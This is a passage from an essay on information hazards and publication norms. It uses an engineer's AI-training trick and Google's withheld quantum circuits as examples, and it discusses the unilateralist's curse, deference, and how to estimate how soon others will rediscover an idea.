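In March 2026, Google published a result without its method. The result was about quantum computing, but it is a good test of this option because outsiders immediately tried to recover the method. Bitcoin and many other systems rely on a kind of encryption that a large enough quantum computer could break. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that breaking it would take about a twentieth as many physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, as people had thought. Google withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would carry out, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which let others verify that a circuit of the stated size existed without seeing it.

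The accompanying paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), explained that Google withheld the circuits because the weakness would be hard to fix. Defenders needed to know how soon an attack might be possible, and they could estimate that from the size of the circuits alone.

The secret lasted two months, until *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described a similar circuit with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5–10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the secret got out through the team's own earlier papers. Four months before the announcement, one of them had described a key technique for multiplication, and Schrottenloher read the papers and "put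 two and two together".

Gidney hadn't expected the secret to last the year even without those papers, because announcing a hidden solution draws attention to the problem and reveals that a solution exists. One response was an open contest in which more than a hundred participants and their AI agents tried to find better circuits, each building on the others' work. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late July the best score was less than half of Google's (lower is better). The contest's task was somewhat easier, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But when the organisers adapted the winning circuit to a setting closer to a real attack, it still needed fewer qubits and operations than Google had reported.

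Gidney concluded that researchers should publish openly. The case is stronger evidence against announcing a result while hiding the method than against staying silent. Gidney had the improvement for about ten months before the announcement, and apparently nobody else published it in that time. We can't tell how much the announcement helped Schrottenloher, since the earlier paper was already out. The secrets we hear about are also a biased sample because, as Nonlinear points out in its summary of writing on information hazards, people can count the attempts at suppression that backfired but not the ones that worked.

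This option achieves very little for the engineer. News that someone has made training 10% cheaper would surprise nobody, and his students and small companies couldn't use it without the method.

#### Quiet publication and outside advice

Publishing without promotion would at least give outsiders the method. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) argues that publicity can matter a good deal, using the case of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists assembled from synthetic DNA. They published their methods in a scientific paper, and media coverage spelled out the implications to a much larger audience. If the "Nobody Cares" model is right, a quiet post would give the laboratories only about two of the 11 months. The engineer shouldn't count on this if the laboratories' AI agents read everything.

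Someone who wants advice should ask for it before telling many people about the idea. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier described at a conference how his team had made bird flu contagious between mammals. A US advisory board later recommended against publishing the work, which led to a long public dispute. Lewis and colleagues warn that such late attempts at secrecy can draw attention to the information they are meant to hide. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, recommended in a 2017 podcast that anyone with a potentially dangerous idea first share it with three trusted people, and tell more only as they come to understand the risks.

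A laboratory is a poor adviser for the engineer, because it could use the trick itself and so would have a reason to tell him to keep it from everyone else. An official body has less of a conflict of interest, and Google consulted the US government before its announcement. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggested independent expert panels for decisions about AI papers.

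### When any of several groups can publish

If other groups have the engineer's trick, any of them can publish it. This shortens the head start, but it also makes somebody more likely to publish an idea that would be better kept quiet. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When many people can each act alone, the action happens too often, because the decision falls to whoever overrates it most. This happens even if everyone is unbiased and wants only the common good.

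Suppose publishing an idea would do more harm than good, and each of *N* groups has a probability *m* of mistakenly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of publishing by mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. With twenty groups it is 88%. If one of the ten is certain to keep quiet, the chance falls only to 61%, so a single careful group can't do much to prevent publication. The chance is lower if the groups tend to make the same mistakes, and it falls to 10% if they all judge alike.

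Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the horsepox work was another example, since it takes only one scientist in a hundred to go ahead with research that the rest would leave alone.

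#### Remedies and their costs

The groups could compare their reasons before anyone acts. But discussing a secret idea may give it away, and the groups may not know who else has it. Each group could instead demand stronger evidence of benefit before publishing, setting the bar higher the more groups there are. Or they could all defer to an institution or a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed it under guidelines that a conference at Asilomar drew up the following year.

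*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the curse assumes people ignore what they can infer from others' silence. A group's decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes. If nobody else has, they have probably all judged the idea harmful, and the group should doubt its own judgement. But if every group kept quiet for this reason, their silence would not be evidence of what they thought. The post therefore argues that a group that favours publishing should do so only some of the time. With fifteen groups that each judge correctly 75% of the time, the probability should be about 15%. The table compares how often this rule and two others go wrong.

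| How the fifteen groups decide | They publish a harmful idea | They withhold a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 99% | Almost never |
| Each publishes 15% of the time when in favour | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

A vote works best by far because it pools everyone's information. But competing AI companies would have to admit they had the idea and agree to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that limiting the vote to those able to act would exclude people who never developed that ability because they thought it was dangerous.

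Others' silence is harder to interpret in AI than in the post's model. AI companies keep methods secret to protect their profits, so the engineer can't infer that the four laboratories with his trick are silent because they think publishing it would be harmful.

#### Useful work that deference can suppress

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that a norm of deference would do more harm than the curse. People who break with the majority already risk punishment and lost funding, and the post lists several who did much good, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often brought progress, but they say that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that science now rewards originality far more than it used to.

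Withholding information can also leave a mistake uncorrected. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin, said that no existing antitoxin could neutralise it, and withheld its genetic sequence for safety. Lewis and colleagues explain that this also kept most other groups from working on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually examined the toxin, they found that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

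These are good reasons not to defer about everything. The case for deference is stronger when deciding whether to publish, because the engineer can still post his trick next year but can't take it back once it's out. If he sets a date to reconsider, deferring only delays the benefit.

### Signs of a bad estimate

Much of the engineer's calculation depends on how soon others would find the trick. This is hard for him to judge because an idea seems obvious once you know it. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus enabled it to kill vaccinated mice. Another group at the same institution then wrote that this result could have been predicted. They may have been right, but a prediction made beforehand would have been much better evidence.

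The engineer can test how obvious his trick is by giving the problem, without the answer, to capable colleagues or AI agents. If several of them find it within a week, his rivals probably will too. He can conclude less from failures, because even if ten independent attempts all fail, the chance of success on each could still be as high as one in four. He should also avoid sending the details to an AI system belonging to one of the laboratories he is worried about.

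People also make the opposite error and think an idea is rarer than it is. According to Nonlinear's summary, if you came up with an idea in a day, in a field you don't know well, the experts have probably had it already.

Another warning sign is that the author gains from the conclusion, as the engineer would gain credit by posting his trick. He could ask himself whether he would be just as pleased if a stranger posted it tomorrow. Under a useful rule in Nonlinear's summary, people who would rather an idea stayed private disclose it first only if they *know* that someone else is about to, not just because someone might.

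Finally, people who say that "someone" would find an idea often don't say who. A better estimate names the groups, what each still has to learn or try, and when they would find it. Gidney's forecast about the quantum circuits was close to this, since Gidney knew which papers gave the secret away and expected someone to work it out within the year. If the engineer can't name anyone, he may still be right, because there are plenty of able people he doesn't know about. But he should then allow for a longer wait than his best guess.

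Someone with such an idea can also write down when he expects others to publish it, keep it to himself, and see what happens. If a laboratory publishes it by then, he has learned that he can predict this fairly well. If nobody does, he can't conclude that nobody found it, but he does know that outsiders are still waiting for it to be published.
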